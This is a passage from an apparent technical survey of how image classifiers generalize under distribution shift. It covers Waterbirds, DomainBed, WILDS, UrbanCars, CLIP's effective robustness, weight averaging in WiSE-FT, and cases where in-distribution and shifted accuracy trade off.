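In the balanced images, the background matches the bird only half the time, so the new layer gains nothing by using it. The objective is still the average loss, and only the data for the last layer have changed. Kirichenko and colleagues took the images from the validation set, the labelled data that developers hold back for choosing settings. They fitted the layer to ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. These are the Waterbirds results in their comparison:

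| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to images a first network got wrong | Validation images, for choosing settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation images | 89.1% | not given |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
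| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, for retraining and choosing settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Ordinary training scores 11 points higher here than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, so differences of one or two points between the specialized methods mean little. The improvement over ordinary training is much larger than that, and higher average accuracy cannot explain it, because average accuracy fell.

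The same procedure had a smaller effect on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and stylized photographs. Accuracy on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 74.5%. This result, too, is better than ordinary accuracy predicts, but only by a few points.

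### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

Waterbirds tests one shortcut that its makers built in. In domain generalization, a developer instead has training data from several sources, called domains, and wants a model that works on a source it has never seen. By 2020, researchers had published many methods for this problem, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight of these methods, including invariant risk minimization and a version of Group DRO, under the same conditions.

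Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, including the coloured digits, the camera traps and PACS, which mixes photographs with art, cartoons and sketches. In each dataset, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven datasets.

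It also beat the best published averages they had found on four standard datasets:

| Dataset | Best published result | Ordinary training in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The margins are small and come only partly from the objective. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 and data augmentation, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. A better network could evidently produce part of the improvement that earlier papers had credited to special methods. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because every method used the same networks and augmentation.

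DomainBed also set up Group DRO differently, using the training domains as groups instead of the combinations of label and known spurious feature used on Waterbirds. A shortcut that works in every training domain can survive this version of the method, as in the two-region example.

### Choosing a model without target data

Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as *λ* or the number of training steps. Researchers usually try several values and keep the model that scores best on held-out data, but under distribution shift this can select the wrong model, as it would with the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings.

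"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tested three procedures for choosing a model. The first holds out part of each training domain and picks the model that scores best on the combined held-out data. The second trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each domain, and picks the settings with the best average score. The third picks the model that scores best on data from the test domain. The paper calls this third procedure an oracle and does not accept it as valid benchmarking, because a developer facing an unseen domain has no such data.

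In the two-region example, suppose the model will be used in a third region, where the background matches the bird half the time. On held-out photographs from the first two regions, the background rule scores 95% and the bird rule scores 90%. Leaving out one region at a time gives the same averages, so both procedures that use no data from the third region select the background rule, which will score 50% there. Only the oracle, which does use that data, selects the bird rule. Without the oracle, a developer could run invariant risk minimization with a suitable *λ*, obtain the model that uses the bird rule, and still reject it during model selection.

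The Waterbirds results avoid this difficulty because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds in both the validation and test images. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation images is therefore close to using the oracle. They acknowledge this, and expect the choice to be noisier if the validation images were as skewed as the training images. The validation set is about a quarter the size of the training set, so with the same skew it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and each would shift that group's accuracy by seven points.

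This dependence goes beyond Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this literature use group-labelled data to choose their settings, even those that do not train on it. They conclude that anyone who has such data should also train on it.

### WILDS and a comparison of 26 algorithms

The datasets in DomainBed are mostly standard research collections. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including camera-trap photos, satellite images and the tissue images of Camelyon17. Its baseline results were consistent with DomainBed's. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that *WILDS* found existing methods poorly equipped for real shifts.

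The WILDS dataset CivilComments resembles Waterbirds more closely. The task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the dataset also labels the likely spurious feature, which is whether a comment mentions a group such as women, Muslims or Black people. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 55.6% after ordinary training, 69.9% with Group DRO and 70.1% with last-layer retraining.

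Jeon and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 26 algorithms and 168 pairs of source and target data, for a total of more than 100,000 models. In 165 of the pairs, they created the shift themselves by choosing which images to train on. Some training sets had a spurious correlation with 1% of counterexamples, some had very few examples of certain attributes, some lacked certain attributes altogether, and some combined these problems. The other three pairs were the camera traps, satellite images and Camelyon17 from WILDS. For the constructed shifts, they chose settings on held-out source data, so no method saw the target. These are the average accuracies on the target data, all with ResNet-18:

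| Method | Constructed shifts, trained from scratch | Constructed shifts, pretrained | Real shifts, trained from scratch | Real shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| PnD, which tries to detect spurious correlations itself | 68.2% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
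| AutoAugment, a standard set of image alterations | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |

Invariant risk minimization was less accurate than ordinary training in all four columns. Group DRO was about as accurate as ordinary training on the constructed shifts and had mixed results on the real ones. Pretraining on ImageNet had a much larger effect than either method, raising the accuracy of ordinary training on the constructed shifts by 19 points.

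Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation gives the best overall performance on both synthetic and real data. Their results support this for pretrained networks, but among networks trained from scratch on the real shifts, all four augmentation methods scored below ordinary training. The advantage of augmentation also does not demonstrate robustness beyond ordinary accuracy, because augmentation improved results even when the source and target data had the same distribution, and the study did not compare models of equal in-distribution accuracy. On the real shifts, a pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 67.8%, so using a larger network alone gave most of the improvement that AutoAugment did.

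These averages cover many kinds of shift, and some researchers argue that such benchmarks test the wrong thing. Still, the averages show that the specialized methods offer little benefit as a general precaution.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each image has a car in the centre, a city or country background, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of them.

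The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in points, from the in-distribution figure:

| Training | Shortcut labels used in training | In-distribution accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
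| Group DRO | Object only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background only | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object only | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

With labels for the background alone, Group DRO cut the accuracy drop caused by an unusual background from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the drop caused by an unusual object more than doubled. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. The way the dataset was built probably explains this. If the groups combine only car type and background, the object still matches the car 95% of the time in each group. A rule that uses only the object therefore has an error of 5% in every group, so Group DRO does little to discourage it.

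Group DRO with one set of labels still lost less accuracy than ordinary training when both cues were misleading. But a developer who tested only for the labelled shortcut would think the problem was almost solved. Steinmann and colleagues criticize the usual evaluation because it confirms that a model avoids a known shortcut but doesn't check whether the model uses meaningful features instead.

Li and colleagues report the same effect on ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When only the last layer was retrained, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 points after training on stylized images. This evidence is weaker because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the six-point difference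 comes from three photographs.

Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who saw one spurious correlation replace another. But Li and colleagues had two spurious correlations in the same training set, and Jeon and colleagues did not test that case. The combined shifts Jeon and colleagues tested joined different kinds of problem, such as a spurious correlation and a missing attribute.

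### Known and unknown shortcuts

Differences in the information available to the methods can explain why they succeeded on Waterbirds but failed in the broad comparisons. Group labels identify the feature that a model should not rely on, and a balanced validation set helps the developer choose settings that reduce reliance on it. The methods had neither in DomainBed or on most of the shifts that Jeon and colleagues tested. CivilComments also fits this explanation, since its data are natural but include labels for the suspected feature.

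Better algorithms cannot fully replace this information. As with the stars and moons, if every waterbird in a collection is on water, the data cannot determine whether a network should learn the bird or the water. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a general form of this result by Lin and colleagues (2022), which is that two causal explanations can produce identical training data but differ in which feature is stable. Any method that works without labels must therefore rely on an assumption about what shortcuts look like.

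Just Train Twice relies on the common assumption that a network learns the shortcut first. It treats the images that a first network misclassifies early in training as those on which the shortcut fails. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. An ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time after one pass through the data, but after two passes they agreed with each shortcut about 71% of the time. When Li and colleagues trained the first network for one pass, the final network's accuracy fell by 8.1 points on unusual backgrounds and 13.3 on unusual objects. With two passes, it fell by 23.3 and 5.3 points. The number of passes determined which shortcut the method suppressed, and choosing that number well requires labelled data.

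PnD needs no shortcut labels for training. In the 2025 comparison, it beat ordinary training by almost six points on the constructed shifts when the networks started from scratch. With pretrained networks it did almost four points worse than ordinary training, and it also did worse on the real shifts. Most developers now start from a pretrained network, so the result with pretrained networks matters more in practice.

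Newer methods tend to need a different kind of information. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, needs no shortcut labels on individual images, but it needs a list of the shortcuts and a way to alter each one, such as swapping the background. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets on a given image. On UrbanCars, its in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, and accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on unusual backgrounds, 2.7 on unusual objects and 5.9 when both were unusual. It did better than Group DRO with both sets of labels, which is good evidence that a developer can suppress several shortcuts together after identifying them.

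*Peel, Don't Whack* describes a growing use of generative models to make such edits, for example by removing a watermark or rewriting an irrelevant phrase. Like partial labels, any collection of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, claims only to mitigate shortcut learning and lists unknown shortcuts and interactions between shortcuts as open problems.

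## The case for larger and more varied training data

Researchers can also change the training images, which most of the methods above leave fixed. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, extra data added at most a couple of points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and sometimes none. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, gained about six points on ImageNet-V2 and far more on other shifted test sets. It is the main evidence that data can lift a model above the linear trend. But CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in several ways, so researchers had to find out which difference mattered and whether the ImageNet trend was a fair baseline for such a model.

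### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI's announcement of CLIP describes the training task as picking the text that came with a given picture from 32,768 randomly chosen snippets. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Training uses a contrastive objective, which raises the similarity of true pairs relative to mismatched ones.

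The trained model can sort pictures into classes without any labelled examples of them. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose description is most similar to the picture:

answer = the class *c* with the largest cos(*f*(picture), *g*("a photo of a *c*"))

Here *f* is the picture network and *g* is the text network. For ImageNet, this uses 1,000 class names and none of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

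OpenAI conjectured that ordinary models do well on benchmarks partly because they are trained for them, like a student who studies only past exam questions. A zero-shot model is not trained on ImageNet, so it cannot learn a cue that holds only in ImageNet's training images. It can still learn spurious cues that appear in both its web training images and the test images.

### The same ImageNet accuracy, different scores elsewhere

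OpenAI's researchers compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test set) | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings and poses) | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
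| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, the last column is a direct estimate of CLIP's effective robustness. The training methods that Taori and colleagues tested had changed effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 by about a point or less.

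The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative because the test's images were selected using the mistakes of a network closely related to ResNet-101. ResNet-101's 2.7% is therefore partly a result of how the test was made. On sketches and renditions, the size of CLIP's advantage may depend on how many such pictures were in its training data. ImageNet-V2 is a stricter test because it contains the same kind of photographs as ImageNet. CLIP lost 6.1 points there, about half of ResNet-101's 11.9. None of the five people tested by Shankar and colleagues lost more than 0.9 points.

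The CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy, averaged over seven natural shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise finds that OpenAI's zero-shot models are well above the ordinary line when accuracy is averaged over the five shifted sets in the table.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had better effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts. They were also more accurate than the corresponding standard models on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2. On the rest of the benchmark, CLIP models generally did no better than standard models.

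Zero-shot CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which is lower than a basic linear classifier trained on raw pixels. OpenAI's researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits.

### Separating the data from the method

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) attributed almost all of CLIP's robustness gain to the source of its training images. They also examined four other possible causes: the number of training images, the use of text in training, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the contrastive objective.

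They ruled out the number of images because earlier experiments had shown that training set size alone does not move models off the line.

Fang et al. (2022) tested whether training on captions makes image models more robust. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. For 94% of these, the text includes the name of the correct class. They trained one set of models on the images and captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same images and their class labels. On most of the natural shifts, both sets showed roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but didn't add effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

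Fang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the web images and removing nearly all of the language. They used YFCC, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces robust models. They took a network already trained on these pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and trained it further as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

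The wording of the text descriptions did not explain the gain either. In more than a hundred trials, some wordings increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone gave little or no effective robustness.

This is good evidence that text is not the direct cause. Text helps indirectly, because captions let models train on huge collections that nobody has labelled. The evidence that variety is the cause is weaker. Fang and colleagues describe the better training data as more diverse, but they compared whole collections without varying or measuring diversity. YFCC and much of ImageNet also come from the same website, so which pictures each collection includes must matter. The YFCC models scored below 40% on ImageNet, so applying the result to OpenAI's much stronger model assumes the same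 causes operate at that scale.

### Mixing sources

If variety by itself produced robustness, pooling two datasets should give a more robust model than either one alone. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity*, using six sources of captioned images. They trained CLIP models with the same type of image encoder on each source, then compared how the models' accuracy on shifted test sets varied with their accuracy on the standard test set.

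| Source | Picture-text pairs | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC (Flickr) | 15 million | None |
| LAION (web pages) | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions (web pages) | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps (Reddit) | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock (stock photographs) | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT (Wikipedia) | 5 million | None |

No source was best on every shift, and the carefully curated Wikipedia pictures did no better than lightly filtered web pages. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources gave the same line.

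Nguyen and colleagues then combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. The line for the mixture fell between the lines for the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line, so doubling the data did not make up for the robustness lost by mixing in the weaker source. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect as training one model on the mixture, so a developer can estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on the combined data.

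These results weaken the case for simply collecting as much varied data as possible. A mixture may be less robust to a particular shift than the best single source, but a developer who doesn't know what shift to expect can't pick that source. A mixture at least avoids the worst choice. Selecting data within a source can also help. LAION was built by filtering web pages with an existing CLIP model, and new models trained on the filtered pairs were more robust to some shifts. Most of these experiments used at most 15 million pairs, under 4% of the number used to train OpenAI's CLIP, so they don't show how mixtures behave at CLIP's scale.

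### What fine-tuning loses and weight averaging recovers

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task. OpenAI's researchers tried a light version of this by fitting a new linear classifier to CLIP's image features on the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Among the shifted sets, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Average accuracy across all seven shifted sets fell by about one point.

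CLIP's effective robustness therefore fell mostly because its accuracy under shift did not improve as much as an ordinary model's would have with a 9.2-point gain on ImageNet. The probit line calculated earlier for ImageNet-V2 predicts 64.2% accuracy for a model that scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 75.4% for one that scores 85.4%. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose from 70.1% to 75.9%, so its effective robustness fell from about six points to half a point, even though it classified more of the pictures correctly.

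One explanation is that fitting to ImageNet labels rewards any cue that predicts them, including cues peculiar to ImageNet. Consistent with this, the only clear gain under shift was on ImageNet-V2, whose makers copied ImageNet's collection process. OpenAI's researchers considered this explanation but said they had no confident answer. The loss of robustness grew with the amount of ImageNet data. With 16 labelled images per class, a classifier on CLIP's features matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. Earlier models trained on huge collections, such as a billion Instagram images, may have gained so little robustness because developers usually fine-tuned them on ImageNet before release.

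Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, WiSE-FT, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). It fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages each parameter of the original model with the same parameter of the fine-tuned one:

*θ* = (1 − *α*) × *θ*₀ + *α* × *θ*₁

Here *θ*₀ stands for the original parameters, *θ*₁ for the fine-tuned ones, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. If a parameter is 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, an *α* of 0.5 gives 0.25. The result is a single network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run.

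The benefit is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the parameters then averages the scores exactly. In a made-up case, the original model gives a sketch of a dog a score of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "wolf", while the fine-tuned model gives it 2 and 3. On a photograph of a wolf, the original model gives 3 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf", while the fine-tuned model gives 1 and 5. Each model gets one picture wrong. With *α* at 0.5, the averaged model gives the sketch 3 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf", and the photograph 2 and 3.5, so it gets both right. This works when the gap between each model's two scores is wider on the pictures it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

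*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* found that accuracy stays high all along the straight path between the original and fine-tuned parameters, although averaging all the layers could easily have produced a useless network because layers interact in nonlinear ways. Earlier work had found the same for models that share part of their training. The averaged models were more accurate under shift than the fine-tuned ones and kept high accuracy on the data used for fine-tuning. A developer still has to choose *α*, and held-out images from the fine-tuning data may be a poor basis for that choice because they give no information about the shift.

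The formula does not depend on how the fine-tuning was done. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combines it with a different fine-tuning method, and also trains new models to imitate the averaged one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of a language model to keep the early version's variety of answers and the later version's accuracy. On competition mathematics problems, averaging raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct.

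### Whether ImageNet is the right baseline

All these estimates of CLIP's effective robustness use ImageNet as the in-distribution test. But zero-shot CLIP did not train on ImageNet, so ImageNet is a shifted test set for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of in-distribution test can decide which models look robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. They also made a second in-distribution test from held-out YFCC pictures, which they labelled by matching captions to class names. On ImageNet-V2, the YFCC models were generally more accurate than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but mostly less accurate than ImageNet models with the same YFCC accuracy.

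An invented example shows how both results can hold together:

| Model | ImageNet | YFCC | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model trained on ImageNet | 70% | 40% | 36% |
| Strong model trained on YFCC | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Weak model trained on ImageNet | 40% | 15% | 13% |
| Weak model trained on YFCC | 15% | 40% | 13% |

The strong YFCC model and the weak ImageNet model both score 40% on ImageNet, so with ImageNet as the in-distribution test, the YFCC model has 23 points of effective robustness. With YFCC as the in-distribution test, the strong ImageNet model has the same advantage over the weak YFCC model. The two strong models are equally accurate on the shifted set. Each looks robust only when the in-distribution test comes from data it did not train on, because its score there understates its ability.

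Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both in-distribution scores, *x* and *y*:

*β*(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*₁ × logit(*x*) + *w*₂ × logit(*y*) + *b*)

The function expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and a regression over many models fits *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. In the invented example, setting both weights to 0.5 and the offset *b* to −0.8 reproduces the shifted scores of all four models, so none has effective robustness.

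They checked the method on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture. With CIFAR-10 as the only in-distribution test, the ImageNet models averaged 3.9 points of effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 and 1.1 on CIFAR-10.1. Adding ImageNet as a second in-distribution test reduced these figures to 0.6 and 0.1. A second predictor never worsens a fit to the same models, so a better fit is weak evidence by itself. But the plane fitted to both tests has only three adjustable numbers, and its predictions for CIFAR-10.2 were wrong by less than one point on average, compared with 2.2 points for the line fitted to CIFAR-10 alone. Shi and colleagues report that the advantage of CLIP-like models over ImageNet models also shrinks when each kind of training data has its own test.

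The six data sources tested by Nguyen and colleagues fit this account. Their content differed greatly, but models trained on them fell on the same line on ImageNet-V2, so any advantage these models share over ImageNet models there may come simply from not having trained on ImageNet.

The correction assumes that the two in-distribution tests are close to each other compared with the shifted set. That is reasonable for sketches but doubtful for ImageNet-V2, which probably resembles ImageNet more than a sample of YFCC does. Nguyen and colleagues keep ImageNet as the reference because it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on general web data. They measure how much accuracy changes between two related test sets, since an ideal model should be as unaffected by the switch between them as people are, whatever data it trained on.

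CLIP's accuracy on the sketches was 35 percentage points higher than that of a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet score, which is a real gain for someone who needs to classify sketches, whichever baseline is used. The choice of baseline does affect whether CLIP is more robust than its general accuracy would predict. The correction is hard to apply exactly to OpenAI's original model because it requires a held-out sample of the training data, and OpenAI has kept those 400 million pairs private.

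## The case that the trend is an artefact of the test sets

Shi and colleagues questioned which in-distribution test to use, while other researchers question the shifted test sets. If a shortcut still works on most of the shifted images, a model that relies on it will do well on them, and accuracy under shift will rise with ordinary accuracy even if every model takes the shortcut. The linear trend would then result from mild test sets, on which methods that remove shortcuts would have little chance to show a benefit.

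### Reversed trends on real data

The clearest sign of a harmful shortcut would be a reversed trend, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned networks on many datasets and reported no such case. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

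Their main experiment used Camelyon17, the tissue images on which models with equal in-distribution accuracy differ widely in accuracy at a new hospital. They took ten copies of one network that differed only in their random starting point and retrained only the last layer of each. They did this with ten random seeds and ten training lengths, from one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, when training length varied, the classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy were less accurate on the shifted images.

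The in-distribution accuracies covered only a narrow range, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers in sets of 24 with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features. These 24,000 classifiers covered a much wider range. For some of the networks, they made it obvious that accuracy on the shifted images rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

On five further datasets, they used standard training methods and recorded both accuracies after every pass. They count four of the five as showing a reversal, but its strength varied:

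- There was a clear trade-off in sorting abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects when the test abstracts came from a different period.
- There was also one on Waterbirds, which is a synthetic shift.
- On the CivilComments toxicity data, the trade-off was pronounced when they fine-tuned the whole network and minimal when they trained only a last layer.
- On yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
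- On hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission, the relation was mostly positive.

### How model selection hides a reversal

If accuracy under shift peaks earlier in training than in-distribution accuracy, the usual practice of keeping the version with the best held-out score discards the most robust versions before anyone tests them under shift. Teney and colleagues showed this with their own classifiers. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling patterns disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. In-distribution accuracy was nearly equal across the points while accuracy under shift varied widely, as Wenzel and colleagues had found.

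They criticize a 2023 benchmark called Spawrious for the same reason. Its makers tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, got 98% to 99% from all of them, and reported no correlation between that accuracy and accuracy under shift. In-distribution accuracy varied so little that the experiment could hardly have found a correlation.

This criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues, who tested CIFAR-10 networks after every pass through the training data and still found them on the line. Training length evidently causes a reversal on some datasets but not others. Teney and colleagues point out that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge of the task, beat all their classifiers on both measures, so the trade-off on that dataset is not a fixed limit. A developer who wants to stop training at the peak also needs labelled data from the new hospital to find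 it.

### A linear example

Teney and colleagues prove that a reversal can occur even in linear regression, and a small version of their setup shows when it does. Suppose a model must predict a number *y* that equals a core feature *x* plus an unpredictable remainder. A spurious feature *s* equals *y* plus noise, and the size of that noise, *α*, depends on where the data come from. The model predicts

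*x* + *b*(*s* − *x*)

where *b* is how much it relies on the spurious feature. If the remainder has variance 1, the average squared error is (1 − *b*)² + *α*²*b*². Let *α* be 0.5 in the training data. Ordinary training then selects a *b* of 0.8, which gives the lowest error there.

| Reliance on the spurious feature (*b*) | Error in distribution (*α* = 0.5) | Error under a mild shift (*α* = 0.7) | Error under a strong shift (*α* = 2) |
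|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 2.60 |

Under the mild shift, the four models keep their order. The model that relies most on the spurious feature loses the most accuracy but is still the best. Under the strong shift, accuracy rises with a little reliance on the feature and then falls with more, as on Camelyon17. The models are identical in both cases, so a test set with a mild shift would show a positive trend without revealing the errors they make under a stronger one.

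### Noisy labels and nuisance features

*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) describes another way to get a reversal. It requires wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features, inputs that carry no information about the class. A model that fits every training label has to memorize the wrong ones, and it can do so by putting large weights on nuisance features. These weights do little harm while the nuisance features stay as they were in training, but they cause errors when a shift changes those features.

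An invented example shows how this reverses the trend. A linear classifier identifies animals in photographs, and 10% of its training labels are wrong. It memorizes each wrong label by giving weight to a tiny mark found only in that photograph, such as a speck of dust in one corner. New photographs from the same camera have no speck in that place, so the weight has no effect on them. Photographs from a camera with a dirty lens have specks everywhere, so the memorized weights do affect the classifier's predictions on them.

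Let the classifier's score for the correct class be normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation 1, where *m* grows with the amount of training data. Suppose that on the dirty camera each of the *k* memorized labels adds random variation with a variance of 0.1. The two accuracies, measured against correct labels, are then

in distribution: Φ(*m*)

out of distribution: Φ(*m* / √(1 + 0.1*k*))

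| Training images | *m* | Wrong labels memorized (*k*) | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy with the dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 40 | 93.3% | 74.9% |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 160 | 97.7% | 68.6% |

More data makes the classifier more accurate on the old camera and less accurate on the new one, because the added data contains more wrong labels to memorize. If all the labels were correct, *k* would be zero and the two accuracies would rise together.

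Wrong labels do damage here because the classifier fits individual labelling errors. The specks predict nothing, unlike colour in the coloured digits, which wrong labels made a better predictor than shape. Stopping training before the classifier memorizes the errors should reduce the damage.

### When a shift exposes a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular test sets do not contain a shift that makes spurious features harmful to accuracy. On these test sets, ordinary training often achieves the highest accuracy under shift, and improvements in in-distribution accuracy usually carry over to the shifted data. Neither should happen if relying on spurious features lowered accuracy under the shift.

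Salaudeen and colleagues call a test set misspecified when models that use all the correlations in the training data still generalize well on it, as Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains. A well-specified test set exposes models to correlations that they should have ignored. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear trend disappears when these conditions hold.

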